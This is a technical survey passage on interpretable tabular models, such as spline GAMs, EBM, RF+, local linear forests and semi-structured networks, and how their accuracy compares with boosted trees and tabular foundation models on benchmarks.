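Six datasets are a small sample, and researchers choose which ones to include. The TALENT benchmark has 300: 100 for regression, 120 for binary classification and 80 for multiclass classification. Dimitriadis and colleagues ran a pairwise spline model, CoGA2M, on all of them and compared it with the published results of other methods. CoGA2M placed 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multiclass classification.

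The model fits each feature with a linear and a cubic spline at each of three levels of detail, with 4, 16 and 64 joints. Together with the raw feature, these make seven terms per curve. Each surface is a weighted sum of seven products, formed by multiplying the matching terms of two features. Training sets the weights, and a penalty on their size discourages unnecessary terms.

The ranking probably understates what the design can do. Dimitriadis and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset, while many competitors had extensive tuning. They also kept the benchmark's default encoding, which turns categories into evenly spaced numbers as if they had a natural order. However, a rank doesn't measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy. On average, the spline model was only slightly better than a standard neural network, and the researchers describe its result as comparable to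 those of the leading methods.

These results are for pairwise models, not purely additive ones. In preliminary trials, the purely additive version did less well, while adding three-feature terms brought no significant improvement and took far longer to compute. On kin8nm, a simulation of an eight-link robot arm, the spline model had an R² of 0.611 and LightGBM, a fast boosting library, had 0.824. This was the spline model's largest deficit among the 40 regression datasets with both scores reported. The hand's position depends on all the joint angles at once, so pairwise terms miss much of the relationship. The spline model had the higher R² on 23 of the 40 datasets.

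CoGA2M's accuracy comes with many components to inspect, because the model includes every pair of features. With 20 features, a reader would have 190 surfaces and 20 curves to inspect, and the surfaces alone contain 1,330 products. With 100 features, there would be 4,950 surfaces. The penalty may shrink many of them, but the model has no separate step that selects a short list.

### Fewer or simpler surfaces

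One response is to limit both the number of surfaces and their shape. Koike's model, BAM, had 15 surfaces in the main comparison, each with a single hill or dip. By default, EBM fits up to five surfaces per feature, which gives 65 of the 78 possible feature pairs on the bike data and all 28 on California housing.

| Model | Housing (RMSE) | Bike rentals (RMSE) | White wine (RMSE) | Titanic (AUC) | Adult income (AUC) | Diabetes (AUC) |
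|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| Additive EBM | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| Pairwise EBM | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |
| XGBoost | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 | 0.838 | 0.928 | 0.823 |

On bike rentals, 15 simple pairwise surfaces remove about two thirds of the gap in squared error between the additive model and XGBoost. Where interactions matter less, restricting the model to simple shapes loses more accuracy than the pairs add. BAM does worse than additive EBM on housing, wine, income and diabetes, and on diabetes it is no better than logistic regression. BAM's lead on Titanic means little because the dataset has only 712 passengers and the margins of error are around ±0.04.

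The settings may explain some of the differences. Koike trained BAM ten times per fold and kept the run with the lowest training error, but left the competing models at or near their defaults. XGBoost's RMSE on housing is 0.469 in Koike's results and 0.443 in the table from Xiong and colleagues, and pairwise EBM beats XGBoost only in Koike's results. When the difference between a pairwise model and a flexible learner is modest, the settings can therefore change which one is more accurate.

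Another response is to choose the pairs more carefully. EBM's standard procedure, FAST, adds the pairs that best explain the errors left by the curves. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, instead get candidate pairs from a *tabular foundation model*, a large network trained in advance, in this case on artificial tables. It takes the training rows of a new dataset as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training.

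TabDistill first gives the dataset to the foundation model TabPFN. For each row, it hides various combinations of features, records how the prediction changes, and estimates which groups of features act jointly. It then counts how often each group appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM as extra terms. The final predictions come entirely from the EBM.

Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing which interactions to include in a model, seven of them variants of their own method, TabDistill. They used 79 small datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features, and allowed between one and eight interactions. On numeric outcomes, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 (lower is better), against 4.6 for FAST and 5.2 for RuleFit, which takes its candidates from decision trees. For classification, the ranks were 3.1, 3.8 and 4.3. The choice of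 method mattered most when the model could include only a few interactions. TabDistill's selections were also more stable than FAST's. On a group of regression datasets, TabDistill with 200 rows recovered 82% of the interactions it chose with 500, while FAST recovered 55%.

On a set of regression problems, an EBM with four of these interactions had an average rank of 2.3, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3 but behind TabPFN at 1.6. Ranks don't measure how large the differences in error were, and this second comparison leaves out an EBM with interactions chosen by FAST, so it can't show how much of the success is due to TabDistill. The method may also choose groups of three features. A model with such a term is no longer pairwise, and the term can't be plotted as a single contour map.

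### Against the newest foundation models

TabPFN, which beat the additive model in that comparison, is a tabular foundation model. Most of the studies above use boosted trees or ordinary neural networks as the standard to beat, but tabular foundation models have since overtaken both on TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets that accepts new methods as they appear.

TabArena summarizes results using the Elo rating system from chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated method does better on a given dataset. The ratings in the original *TabArena* (2025) paper show how much tuning affects the comparison. "Ensembled" means the final prediction combines several tuned versions of the same method, and RealMLP is a neural network.

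| Method | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |

With default settings, EBM and LightGBM perform about equally well. Tuning and ensembling add 326 points to LightGBM and 90 to EBM, leaving a gap of 240 points. With that gap, EBM should beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. A benchmark that leaves every model at its defaults, as Zschech and colleagues mostly did, can therefore understate how much accuracy a team that tunes its models would lose by using an additive structure. EBM also includes pairwise interactions unless the user turns them off, so a purely additive version would presumably rate lower.

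Additive models compare better with random forests than with boosted trees. In an undated copy of the leaderboard in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, tuned and ensembled EBM has a rating of 1272, about 160 points below LightGBM but 101 above a random forest that was also tuned and ensembled. That 101-point lead corresponds to EBM winning on almost two thirds of the datasets, so a model made of curves and surfaces may well be more accurate than a random forest.

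The top of the leaderboard has changed a lot since 2025. In September 2026, a version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first in all five of the benchmark's views, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). In the November table in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods, the foundation model Kumo-Tabular has a rating of 1957, TabPFN-3 has 1626, and tuned and ensembled LightGBM has 1411. With a 546-point gap, LightGBM would be expected to beat Kumo-Tabular on only about 4% of datasets. EBM rated well below LightGBM on both earlier leaderboards, so it is probably even further behind Kumo-Tabular.

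Ratings don't measure how large the differences in error are. TabArena also reports how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset than a given method's, averaged across datasets. For tuned LightGBM, this gap was 9.0% in the 2025 paper and 17.1% in the table in *TabPFN-3.5*, mainly because competing methods improved. For EBM, tuned and ensembled, it was already 14.4% in 2025. Additive models may still roughly match XGBoost on many datasets, but this no longer means that they match the best available predictor.

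### Predicting inside a gap in the data

In all these comparisons, the test and training rows come from the same population. A user may also need predictions for feature combinations that the training data don't cover, where a restricted model could have an advantage. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this by comparing their pairwise spline model with LightGBM on out-of-distribution data.

The study started with 48 regression datasets that had only numeric features. For each dataset, it held out the rows in a connected region of the interior as the test set and trained the models on the rest. To find regions that were hard to predict, an evolutionary search moved the region around, each time training a simpler learner on the rows outside it and testing that learner on the rows inside. The search saved a split whenever the learner's R² fell to a new low, and the final comparison used only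 the hardest of three groups of splits. The search finished in reasonable time and produced usable splits for 40 datasets. For 28 of them, the simpler learner was a nearest-neighbor method, which averages the outcomes of similar rows, and for the other 12 it was a support vector machine.

The measure was the drop in each model's R² from an ordinary test set to the cut-out region. The spline model lost less than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets in the main comparison. The mean difference in R² loss was 0.247, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.488. On concrete strength, for example, the spline model fell from 0.934 to 0.750 and LightGBM from 0.909 to 0.478.

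Additive structure is a plausible reason. If the missing region contains middle-aged people with middle incomes, the training data still include middle-aged people with other incomes and people of other ages with middle incomes. Only the combination is missing, so the separate curves for age and income have data along their whole length. Dimitriadis and colleagues make this argument for one- and two-feature terms in general. They also credit the smoothness of splines, but that explanation is harder to assess because they set the model's explicit penalty on rough curves to zero in these experiments.

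The 22 datasets are what remained after exclusions, and the exclusions matter. The researchers dropped datasets on which both models had an R² below 0 in the missing region, both had more than 0.9 there, or neither reached 0.5 on the ordinary test. Their supplementary table lists 18 such datasets: 12 under the first rule, three more that failed only the ordinary test, and three that were too easy. One dataset of laptop prices stayed in the comparison although both models scored below 0, at −0.012 for the spline model and −2.356 for LightGBM. It contributes more to the average than any other dataset. The listed scores make it possible to recompute the result with different selections:

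| Datasets included | Spline model lost less | Mean difference in R² | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 22 in the main comparison | 18 | 0.247 | 0.12 |
| Without laptop prices | 17 of 21 | 0.158 | 0.12 |
| All 40 | 24 of 40 | −8.2 | 0.05 |

Removing laptop prices reduces the average advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Adding back the 18 excluded datasets reduces it much more. LightGBM lost less on 12 of them, and on two datasets about computer activity the spline model's R² fell to −111 and −232, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM. A tree predicts from averages of training outcomes, which usually keeps its predictions within a sensible range. A product of two splines can become very large where there are no data to constrain it, which may have happened here.

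Someone who deploys a model doesn't know beforehand whether both models will fail on a new region, and an R² of −232 means errors far larger than those from always guessing the average. These are reasons to keep the datasets on which both models fail, even though neither model would be of any use there. The choice of search method may also favor the splines. Nearest neighbors and trees both predict by local averaging, so a region chosen to be hard for nearest neighbors is likely to be hard for trees too. On the six included datasets where a support vector machine guided the search, the spline model's mean advantage was only 0.07, but six datasets are too few to be conclusive.

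## Does adding a linear part to a random forest preserve its accuracy?

In most published tests, adding a linear part to a random forest makes its predictions somewhat more accurate. The trees can still model interactions, and the linear part may help with steady trends, which trees can only approximate in steps. However, the combined model is often less interpretable than the term "linear part" suggests.

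### A tree as a regression on its own splits

RF+ rests on a little-known fact, which Agarwal and colleagues take from earlier work by Klusowski and Tian. A fitted tree makes exactly the same predictions as an ordinary least-squares regression on features constructed from its splits. A split that sends N_L training rows left and N_R rows right becomes a feature z with three possible values:

z = √(N_R / N_L) for rows that go left

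z = −√(N_L / N_R) for rows that go right

z = 0 for rows that never reach the split

A tree that predicts house prices might be trained on ten houses with an average price of $300,000. Its first split separates eight small houses, which average $260,000, from two large ones, which average $460,000. Its second and final split divides the small houses by age into four newer ones, which average $290,000, and four older ones, which average $230,000.

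| Leaf | Rows | z for the size split | z for the age split | Prediction (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, newer | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 290 |
| Small, older | 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 230 |
| Large | 2 | −2 | 0 | 460 |

The two z columns are uncorrelated in the training rows, so we can work out each coefficient separately:

b = √(N_L · N_R) · (ȳ_L − ȳ_R) / (N_L + N_R)

Here ȳ_L and ȳ_R are the average outcomes on the two sides of the split. The formula gives −80 for size and 30 for age, so the whole tree is

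price = 300 − 80·z_size + 30·z_age

For a small, newer house, the prediction is 300 − 40 + 30 = 290. The size term moves the prediction from the overall average to the average for small houses, and the age term then moves it to the leaf's average. In a deeper tree, the terms add up along the path in the same way.

A tree can be seen as a least-squares regression with two weaknesses. Its columns are all step functions, many of them confined to a small region, so it needs many columns to fit a steady trend. Its coefficients are also unpenalized, even when each leaf holds a single row and there are almost as many columns as rows.

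### What RF+ changes

RF+ keeps the splits of an ordinary random forest and replaces the regression inside each tree:

1. Compute the split features of the tree for every training row, including rows that were not in the tree's random resample.
2. Append the raw value of each feature that the tree splits on.
3. Regress the outcome on all these columns with a penalized model. For numeric outcomes, the default is ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. For classes, it is logistic regression with the same penalty.
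4. Average the predictions over all trees.

In the house example, the new regression has four columns besides the constant, which are the two split features plus size and age. The original tree predicts $460,000 for every large house, but RF+ can predict a higher price for the larger of two large houses.

As in other hybrid models, the added columns don't limit what the trees can express. The penalty does restrict the fit, and RF+ chooses the penalty strength λ by leave-one-out prediction, which estimates the error on each row from a fit without that row. A fast approximation avoids refitting the model for every row. The error estimate is probably somewhat too low, because the left-out row may already have influenced where the tree split.

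### How much accuracy RF+ gains

Agarwal and colleagues compared RF+ with an ordinary forest on 24 regression tasks and four classification datasets. They averaged each score over 32 random splits of the data, each using 80% of the rows for training. RF+ had the higher R² on 23 of the 24 regression tasks. The forest had an R² of 0.1 or less on six of the 24, so they concentrated on the other 18.

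| Tasks | Measure | RF+ scored higher on | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 regression tasks with meaningful signal | R² | 17 | 4.4% |
| 4 classification datasets | F1 score | 3 | 3.6% |
| 4 classification datasets | Area under the precision-recall curve | 4 | 2.3% |

The gains are relative, so a 4.4% gain would raise an R² of 0.300 to 0.313. They are small but consistent, and there is no sign that the linear columns reduce accuracy.

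The 23 wins out of 24 on the regression tasks are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 24 tasks come from one dataset of 472 cancer cell lines. Each task is to predict the response to a different drug from the same 5,000 gene measurements. If these genes have roughly linear effects, RF+ will do well on most of the drugs. The classification datasets are more varied, but there are only four.

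The baseline is also a plain random forest, which rates well below boosted trees on TabArena, so RF+ may improve on it slightly and still be less accurate than the best methods. It would also have been useful to compare RF+ with a penalized linear model alone. With 5,000 features and 472 rows, the linear model might match RF+ on some drugs, which would suggest that the trees add little accuracy for those drugs.

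The accuracy results also don't show that the linear columns are responsible for the gain, because RF+ adds a penalty at the same time. In a separate study of breast cancer subtypes, the random forest classified 86.1% of cases correctly, RF+ with ridge regression 87.3%, and RF+ with logistic regression 88.4%. Both versions of RF+ include the raw features, so almost half of the improvement came from replacing ridge regression with logistic regression, which is designed for classification.

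### From importance scores to MDI+

The main thing a user reads from RF+ is an importance score for each feature. The usual score for forests, and the default in the scikit-learn library, is the mean decrease in impurity (MDI). For each feature, MDI adds up how much a tree's splits on that feature reduce the squared error, then averages over trees.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, within one tree, a feature's MDI divided by the variance of the outcome equals the R² of a regression that uses only the split features for that feature. In the house example, the size split reduces the mean squared error by 6,400 and the age split by 720. If the ten prices have a variance of 8,000, the R² is 0.80 for size and 0.09 for age.

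These are training-set values, with the bias that this implies. For a tree whose splits are fixed in advance, the expected score is

E[MDI of feature k] = MDI without noise + σ² · (number of splits on k) / n

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose a tree grown on 1,000 rows splits 100 times on a feature that has no effect. The feature's expected score is still a tenth of the noise variance. In practice the bias should be worse, because the same noisy outcomes also determine where the tree splits. It also differs between features. Those with many distinct values offer more places to split, while correlated features compete with each other for splits, so irrelevant features can overtake relevant ones.

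MDI+ makes the score closer to a test-set measure. To score age, it replaces every column that doesn't come from age with that column's average, then predicts each row using coefficients estimated without that row. It compares these predictions with the outcomes using R² or another measure that suits the problem. The columns for age include its raw value, so the score captures all of a steady trend even if the tree splits on age only once or twice.

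One test used 250 simulated rows with 100 features. Fifty were correlated with each other, and six of those affected the outcome. When the signal was weak and the correlation high, MDI ranked the independent, irrelevant features above the six that affected the outcome. TreeSHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, did the same. MDI+ ranked the six features highest on average at every level of correlation.

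The ridge penalty was essential to MDI+ on small samples. With gene data and trees grown down to single rows, ordinary MDI identified the relevant features better than versions of MDI+ that had leave-one-out prediction but no penalty. With the penalty added, MDI+ again did better than ordinary MDI.

On the real drug data, MDI+ produced more stable rankings than competing methods. Agarwal and colleagues counted how many different genes appeared in the top ten across the 32 divisions of the data, and MDI+ had the fewest for 22 of the 24 drugs. The original study of these cell lines had linked some genes to particular drugs, and MDI+ ranked all but one of these genes in the top five for the corresponding drug. The exception, *MDM2*, ranked 17th, still higher than under any other method.

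A stable ranking is useful to a laboratory that can follow up only a few genes, but it doesn't show the direction or shape of a gene's effect. RF+ doesn't provide a short formula for them either. Its forests in the drug study had 100 trees, each with its own regression. A user could average the slopes for one gene over all the trees, but the split features for that gene can also rise in steps, so the average slope would give only part of the trend.

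### A linear model followed by a forest

A simpler design produces a single set of slopes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, describes a procedure called LM+RF that fits a linear model, trains a random forest on its residuals, and adds the two predictions:

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ + forest(x)

The slopes come from an ordinary linear regression, so a user can read them as the best straight-line summary of the data. They aren't the full effects of the features, because the forest may add to or cancel part of a trend. Fitting the linear part first can also bias the slopes when the features have nonlinear effects as well.

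Bühlmann says that a linear model combined with a random forest (LM+RF) typically predicts better than a plain forest when the true function is the sum of a linear and a nonlinear part. However, the published percentages mostly measure the benefit of *anchor boosting*, a training method for data collected under varying conditions. It gives extra weight to errors that vary with the recorded conditions, so that the model's predictions stay more accurate when those conditions change.

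In one of Bühlmann's simulations, LM+RF alone had about five times the median error of a plain random forest, even though the outcome was partly linear in two features. Hidden and recorded background factors affected both the features and the outcome, and the test data shifted the features far beyond their training range. The two methods can be compared indirectly through anchor boosting with LM+RF, which had a median error 15.2% below that of the forest and 83.3% below that of LM+RF alone. If the forest's median error is set to 100, the anchor version's is 84.8 and that of LM+RF alone is 84.8 / 0.167, or about 508.

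The likely reason is that a forest's predictions level off outside the training data, while a straight line keeps rising or falling. Bühlmann suggests that this inability to extrapolate is why forests predict poorly under large shifts. But a line helps only if its slope is still accurate under the new conditions. In this simulation, the background factors had distorted the slope, and the error grew with distance from the training data.

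When the test data resemble the training data, a linear first step seems to do little harm. Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *Local Linear Forests*, tested a close relative of LM+RF on a standard artificial problem:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

They fitted the linear part to half of the training rows with the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They then trained a forest on the linear part's residuals for the other half. With 1,000 rows and between 10 and 50 features, the combination was about as accurate as an ordinary forest. With ten features and high noise, it was the most accurate of the methods tested, even though each part was trained on only half of the data.

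### A different line at every point

The main proposal of Friedberg and colleagues, the *local linear forest*, has no global slopes. It treats the forest as a way of finding similar cases. To predict at a point x₀, each tree gives equal weight to the training rows in the same leaf as x₀ and no weight to the rest. Averaging over trees gives row i a weight αᵢ, and an ordinary forest predicts the weighted average Σ αᵢyᵢ. A local linear forest uses the same weights to fit a line around x₀, choosing m and t to minimize

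Σ αᵢ · (yᵢ − m − t·(xᵢ − x₀))² + λ‖t‖²

The prediction is m, the height of the line at x₀. The vector t holds the local slopes, and the last term penalizes their size.

Suppose we want to predict the price of a house of 100 square meters, and the similar houses found by the forest average 90 square meters and $270,000. An ordinary forest predicts $270,000. If prices among those houses rise by $3,000 per square meter, the local line predicts $300,000, before any shrinkage from the penalty. The correction matters most near the edge of the data, where all the similar cases lie on one side.

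The method also changes how trees grow. Before each split, it fits a ridge regression to the rows in that part of the tree and chooses the split that best explains the residuals. On the artificial problem above, ordinary trees split most often on x₄, which has the strongest linear effect. The modified trees rarely split on x₄ or x₅ and instead split on the features with curved or joint effects. The penalty and the new splitting rule seem to matter, because an earlier version by Bloniarz and colleagues, which had neither, reduced the mean squared error on this problem by only about 5%.

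The local linear forest had a lower error than the ordinary forest in 17 of the 18 combinations of true function, number of features and sample size that Friedberg and colleagues report. On the problem above with five features, its RMSE was 2.03 against 2.36 for the forest at 500 rows, and 1.18 against 1.32 at 10,000. It did better even on a function close to a staircase, which should suit ordinary trees. The exception was a smooth curve in one feature, with four irrelevant features and 10,000 rows, where its RMSE was 0.42 against 0.28 for the forest.

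The size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison forests were honest, meaning that they used separate rows to choose splits and to compute leaf averages. This can reduce a forest's accuracy, and the local lines may partly make up for that. Some of the listed errors are also hard to believe. With 20 features and 500 rows, the forest's RMSE on the problem above is 8.82, which is worse than always guessing the average outcome.

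This design improves predictions but gives the user no linear component to interpret, because the slopes differ from point to point and the penalty shrinks them toward zero. Friedberg and colleagues use the slopes only to correct predictions and leave open whether they are good estimates of local effects.

### Capping the interactions instead

Hiabu and colleagues' random planted forests address the same weakness without linear terms, by adding up the outputs of a family of trees. If the analyst caps the interactions, the cap restricts the whole model.

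A family of trees starts with one tree per feature, each with a single leaf. At every step, the algorithm tries a random selection of splits across the family and makes the one that most reduces the squared residuals. It then adds the average residual on each side of the split to that tree's output. If the best split divides a leaf of the age tree by income, the algorithm puts the two new pieces in a separate tree for age and income and keeps the original age leaf. An ordinary tree would replace the leaf and lose the shared estimate of the effect of age.

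Hiabu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 500 rows. The table shows the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true function, so lower is better.

| True function | Features in the data | Random forest | Planted forest, pairs only | Planted forest, no cap | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two smooth curves | 30 | 0.428 | 0.128 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| Two curves with jumps | 30 | 0.499 | 0.191 | 0.206 | 0.228 |
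| Three curves and two interactions | 30 | 1.317 | 0.313 | 0.320 | 0.366 |
| Two interactions only | 30 | 1.735 | 0.732 | 0.576 | 0.604 |
| Ten smooth curves | 10 | 5.924 | 0.449 | 0.520 | 0.529 |

The planted forests had less than half the error of the random forest on every problem. A stricter cap of one feature per tree reduced the error further when the true function was additive, to 0.088 on the two smooth curves. A spline model had an even lower error on that problem, 0.058, but almost three times the error of the one-feature planted forest on the curves with jumps.

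The cap can increase the error even when it matches the true function. In the fourth row, the true function contains only pairwise effects, yet allowing only pairs raised the error from 0.576 to 0.732. The algorithm can only grow a tree for two features from a tree for one of them, and it is unlikely to make that first split on a feature that matters only in combination, because the split alone barely improves the fit.

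These simulations make all the tuned methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because the researchers chose the settings by comparing predictions with the true function, which real users don't know. When they chose settings by cross-validation instead, the errors of planted forests and XGBoost were 8% to 31% higher. Planted forests also compare less well with other methods when many features matter. With ten relevant features and interactions between them, XGBoost was the most accurate method.

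A user can plot the entire model as curves if the cap is one, or as curves and heat maps if the cap is two. Without a cap, the model is as hard to read as other large sets of trees.

### Rewriting shallow trees as curves and surfaces

Such plots don't necessarily require a new kind of forest. Yang and colleagues showed how to rewrite an existing set of shallow trees exactly as an additive model with interactions. Every leaf adds a constant to the prediction for rows that meet its conditions. A leaf whose conditions involve only age belongs to the curve for age, and one whose conditions involve age and income belongs to the surface for that pair. Adding up the leaves in each group gives all the curves and surfaces.

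The surfaces may still contain effects of single features. Lengerich and colleagues devised a further step that subtracts the average of each row and column from that row or column and adds it to the corresponding curve, repeating until nothing changes. The predictions stay the same throughout.

Yang and colleagues used XGBoost, not a random forest. Boosting can work with shallow trees because each tree corrects the ones before it, whereas each tree in a forest has to predict the outcome by itself and usually needs more depth. The results from Yang and colleagues show how much accuracy depends on depth. The simulated function is the artificial problem described above, which has very little noise.

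| Maximum depth | Simulated function (RMSE) | Bike rentals, log scale (RMSE) | Simulated credit decisions (AUC) | Credit card default in Taiwan (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.423 | 0.662 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.413 | 0.754 | 0.774 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.401 | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.395 | 0.753 | 0.775 |

On bike rentals, increasing tree depth from one to two gives about 95% of the reduction in squared error that comes from increasing it from one to five. On the two credit datasets, depth hardly matters beyond two. On the simulated function, which has no interaction of more than two features, deeper trees do worse because they fit noise.

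An exact rewriting can still be too long to read. The depth-two model of credit card default had 18 curves and 97 surfaces. Yang and colleagues required some curves to only rise or only fall, then removed the terms that contributed least to accuracy. This left 15 curves and 24 surfaces, and the AUC fell only from about 0.774 to 0.772. On the simulated function, the same kind of pruning reduced 10 curves and 45 surfaces to the five curves and one surface that the true function contains, and also lowered the test error. The approach doesn't extend to the deep trees of an ordinary forest, because tables for interactions among four or more features quickly become too large to process.

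Rewriting the trees also doesn't remove the steps in their predictions. On the simulated function, which is smooth, the depth-two trees had an RMSE of 0.509. GAMI-Net, a neural network that also consists of one-feature curves and two-feature surfaces, but continuous ones, had an RMSE of 0.149.

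## Does adding a linear or additive part to a neural network preserve its accuracy?

A neural network with a linear or additive part attached usually predicts about as well as the same network alone. This interpretable part is harder to estimate correctly, because the network can absorb its effects without changing any prediction. A common correction applied during training can make the predictions worse, but another common one, applied after training, leaves them unchanged.

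### Why the slopes are not identifiable

The prediction of a semi-structured network is

f = Xb + Ug

The table X has one row per case and one column per structured feature, plus a column of ones for the constant. b contains the slopes. U contains the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and g contains the weights of the final layer. Xb is the structured component and Ug is the remainder. The network may take as input the same features, other data such as images and text, or both. To get curves instead of straight lines, the analyst replaces each column of X with several spline terms, and the algebra stays the same.

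As with the slope for age in the earlier example, b is not identifiable if the network takes the features in X as input. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, write the network's output as a linear trend, Xm, plus some other function h. For any set of numbers c,

Xb + (Xm + h) = X(b + c) + (X(m − c) + h)

The fitted value of b therefore depends on details of training such as the starting weights.

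The resulting slopes can be useless. In a simulation by Rügamer, the true slopes were evenly spaced between −2.5 and 2.5, and the uncorrected estimates had an RMSE above 1.5 in most settings. With ten slopes, setting all of them to zero would give an RMSE of about 1.6.

The uncorrected estimates are sometimes close to the true values. This happened in similar simulations in *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020), a later version of the paper by Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, when the sample was large and training used small batches of rows. In a model of US flight delays, a correction barely changed most of the curves but made the effects of scheduled departure and arrival times noticeably larger. A user can't tell from the model's accuracy whether a correction would change the estimates much.

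### Removing the trend during training

Orthogonalization settles the question with a rule: any part of the prediction that is linear in X belongs to b. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein built this rule into the network. Their model regresses each column of U on X and passes on only the residuals:

P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

f = Xb + (I − P)Ug

Multiplying a column of numbers by P gives its least-squares fit on X, and multiplying it by I − P gives the residual. The residual is uncorrelated with every structured feature, so only one value of b is compatible with a given set of predictions.

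Rügamer later proved that this rule doesn't limit what the whole model can fit, provided X has more rows than columns. Any trend that the rule removes from Ug can go into b, so the model can make the same predictions on the training rows with or without the rule. If the constrained model predicts worse, the drop in accuracy must come from training.

Training causes problems because networks usually learn from small batches of rows, and the model computes P separately for each batch. If a batch has no more rows than X has columns, a regression on X can normally fit any set of numbers in that batch exactly, so the residuals are all zero and the network's contribution disappears. This happens more easily with curves than with slopes because curves need more columns. Five features with nine spline terms each make 45 columns, so a batch of 32 rows would remove the network's contribution entirely.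 A batch of 64 would preserve only about 30% of the variation in a column of random numbers.

Rügamer also found that the constrained model needed more training steps, and that the number of extra steps grew with the number of structured features. The model's prediction for one case also depended on which other cases were in the same batch, which adds an error whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Switching off the projection at prediction time removes this dependence, because by then the network has learned to produce outputs nearly uncorrelated with X.

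The simulations in *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* suggested that batch size made no notable difference. However, they measured how well the model recovered its slopes, and the true function was linear, so a network that contributed nothing would not have harmed these results.

### Removing the trend after training

Rügamer's alternative is to train the model without any constraint and correct it once at the end. The correction regresses the network's output on X and moves the fitted trend into the structured component:

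shift = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Ug)

new b = b + shift

new remainder = Ug − X · shift

Take three cases with x = −1, 0 and 1, a fitted slope of b = 1, and network outputs of −1, −2 and 3. Both x and the network's output average zero, so we can ignore the constant. The slope of the network's output on x is

[(−1)(−1) + (0)(−2) + (1)(3)] / [(−1)² + 0² + 1²] = 4/2 = 2

The slope b therefore rises from 1 to 3.

| x | Linear part before | Network output before | Linear part after | Remainder after | Prediction, before and after |
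|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The new remainder is high at both ends and low in the middle, so the best straight line through it is flat, and nothing more can go into b. The model's predictions and accuracy are the same as before.

The correction takes little computation, even on large datasets. XᵀX and Xᵀ(Ug) are sums over rows, so adding them up batch by batch gives exactly the same result as using the full table. For new cases, the model applies the shift calculated from the training data, which also leaves those predictions unchanged.

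If X contains penalized spline terms, an ordinary regression moves too much of the network's output into the curves and can make them overfit. Rügamer solves this by including the same penalty in the correcting regression. If X has more columns than the data have rows, the regression can move the network's entire output on the training rows into the structured component. That component then appears to explain everything, although it may explain very little about new cases.

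The correction also works when the network learns the curves, as in a neural additive model. Rügamer fitted one, with an added unrestricted network, to US data on Covid-19 infections. Before the correction, the model's map showed a cluster of raised infection rates in the northeast, but afterwards the raised rates were mainly in the south. Both maps come from the same trained model, and the correction did not change its predictions.

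Another option is to make it harder for the network to absorb the trend. *LiD-GLM* (2026) does this by limiting how sharply the network can bend a linear model. This makes the slopes more stable but not fully identifiable, so the method also applies a version of the correction after training.

### What the corrected slopes describe

Writing out the corrected slopes in full shows that they depend only on the model's predictions:

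new b = b + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Ug) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Xb + Ug) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf

The last expression is the least-squares regression of f on X. In the example, regressing the predictions −2, −2 and 4 on x gives (2 + 0 + 4)/2 = 3, regardless of how the model had divided them. Anyone can therefore compute these slopes for a random forest, boosted trees or any other black box that returns predictions. A network with no linear part would have the same corrected slopes as a semi-structured network if the two made the same predictions.

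For models trained on squared error, the slopes may not even depend on the network. If training has fully converged and there is no penalty on b, no change in b can reduce the training error further. The model's residuals are then uncorrelated with every column of X, so Xᵀ(y − f) = 0, and

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The right-hand side is the ordinary linear regression of the outcome on the features. Analysts usually stop training early to avoid overfitting, so the two sets of slopes will differ somewhat. But a user who wants only the slopes could get nearly the same ones from a linear regression, which takes a fraction of a second.

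The reason to include a structured part may instead be that it helps the network to train. Rügamer compares it to the residual connections in deep networks, which carry a layer's input directly to a later layer. Deep networks can in principle learn to pass an input through unchanged, but this is surprisingly hard to train, and a direct connection makes it unnecessary. Similarly, a linear part represents linear effects directly, so the rest of the network does not have to learn them.

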